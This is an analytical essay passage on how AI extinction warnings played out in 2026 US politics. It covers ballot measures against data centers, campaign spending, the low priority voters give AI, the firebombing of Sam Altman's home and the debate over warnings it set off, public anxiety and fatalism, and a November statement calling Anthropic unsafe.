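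Candidates talked about AI more than in any earlier American election. According to WilmerHale, politicians in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These subjects affect people now or concern something they have already experienced. Sanders wanted candidates to discuss superintelligence too, saying that they "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). His appeal suggests that most candidates were not yet doing so in late September, two weeks after the alarm.

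Opposition to data centers produced the clearest results. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict construction in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

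Counting these votes as votes against superintelligence would be a mistake. WilmerHale's *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026), published two weeks before the election, treated grid costs and data centers as a separate election issue. Concern about AI's environmental effects had also been growing for reasons unrelated to extinction. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about those effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

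A voter who fears extinction might still support a local data center ban to slow AI down, and ballots do not record voters' reasons. Surveys of voters in towns with and without such measures could help separate the motives. Without such surveys, the simpler explanation is that residents near a proposed data center object to its noise, cost and pollution, as people have long objected to power plants and factories.

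The fear of catastrophe may have mattered more in campaign finance. Janssen describes heavy spending in 2026 by rival groups funded by the technology industry. Transformer concluded that groups aligned with the AI industry did poorly and those favoring AI safety did well. A group's record also depends on which candidates it chose, so these results do not by themselves show a victory for the people who issued the warnings. Any group that mostly backed Democrats in competitive races would have done well. A fairer test would compare a group's candidates with similar Democrats who received no such support.

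Even if AI had little effect on the election, the result could change AI policy substantially. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) explains that it disrupted Republican plans to override state laws on AI and privacy. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it unless two thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

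### Why a feared danger ranks low

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about or vote on. It differs from concern because a person can be concerned about dozens of problems but give priority to only a few. The September polls asked about AI directly, whereas Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list, so AI competes with prices, immigration and every other issue.

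*AI 2027* forecast that 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. Gallup's measure had shown no increase by August 2026, but the alarm came in September, so later readings will better show whether it changed people's priorities.

Even if the forecast comes true, only 4 percent of Americans will name AI as the country's main problem, and some of them will be thinking about jobs or electricity. In POLITICO's poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. These views can be compatible. Someone may think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years and still worry more about this month's rent, which is certain to be due. People may also not know what they could do about AI, and so focus on problems that they or their representatives can affect.

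Politicians will do less about AI when voters give it low priority. A senator who votes against an AI law supported by 70 percent of voters risks little if almost none of them will remember the vote. An industry that cares intensely about the law can then have more influence than the majority.

Protests have been small as well. In February 2026 a couple of hundred people marched past the London offices of AI companies, and the organizers called it the largest protest of its kind so far. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a nuclear freeze. That movement had a simple demand and drew on decades of fear, and its churches, unions and local branches could bring people to a rally. Campaigners against data centers have some of the same advantages, since a planned building has a specific location, neighbors and a town council that can refuse a permit.

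### Violence, anxiety and fatalism

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors said he had been carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity. The attack happened five months before Coxon's post, so it was not caused by the September alarm, but it did start an argument about older warnings.

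Altman wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. He was thinking first of a critical magazine article about himself, which did not predict extinction. Some defenders of the industry blamed the attack on people who say that AI will kill everyone. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, condemned the attack and insisted on peaceful methods.

Both sides have a reasonable point. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone he knows may think violence is justified, and a warning that names the executives can give him a target. But tens of millions of people had heard such warnings by April and almost none of them attacked anyone, so the warnings cannot explain the attack on their own. Investigators would need to know what the attacker read, when he began planning and what else was happening in his life. Yudkowsky called for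 governments to enforce an international ban, with airstrikes on data centers if necessary. He did not endorse attacks by individuals, but an angry reader might ignore that distinction.

Violence would also be unlikely to slow AI down. Several companies in at least two countries are building similar systems, and each could replace its chief executive within days. An attack makes it easier to portray peaceful critics as dangerous, which gives campaigners a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to prevent another.

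Evidence on ordinary anxiety is thinner. In September, journalists found people worrying about AI at work and at home, but such stories cannot establish how common the worry was or whether it harmed anyone. Nearly a quarter of Americans had told YouGov that spring that they felt scared, but someone can report feeling scared and still sleep well. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and ask about sleep, plans and medical help as well as opinions.

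Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome, and it depends less on the size of a risk than on whether people think they can reduce it. Suppose one person thinks the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent whatever governments do, while another thinks it is 10 percent but that a good law would cut it to 5. Only the second person has a reason to support the law, even though the first is far more pessimistic.

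The closest historical evidence is mixed. After *The Day After* aired, people had less faith that they could help prevent nuclear war but were more willing to campaign against it. In September 2026, most respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. People who had given up would have little reason to want that, so most people had probably not become fatalistic. The poll does not rule out despair in a smaller group, such as students who see no point in training for a career.

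### The November statement on Anthropic

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 extinction statement, released a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had signed the 2023 statement. The signers of the new statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

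The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark had signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Coxon had made a similar accusation two months earlier, which may have encouraged some people to sign, but the February decision and the planned sale of shares were reason enough for a statement in November.

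The list of names does not measure how many experts expect a catastrophe. The signers included Pinker, who has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are misguided, and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Someone who expects disaster can sign because Anthropic is building the technology anyway, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can sign because Anthropic keeps talking about it. Both think the company's words and actions don't match, but they disagree about which should change.
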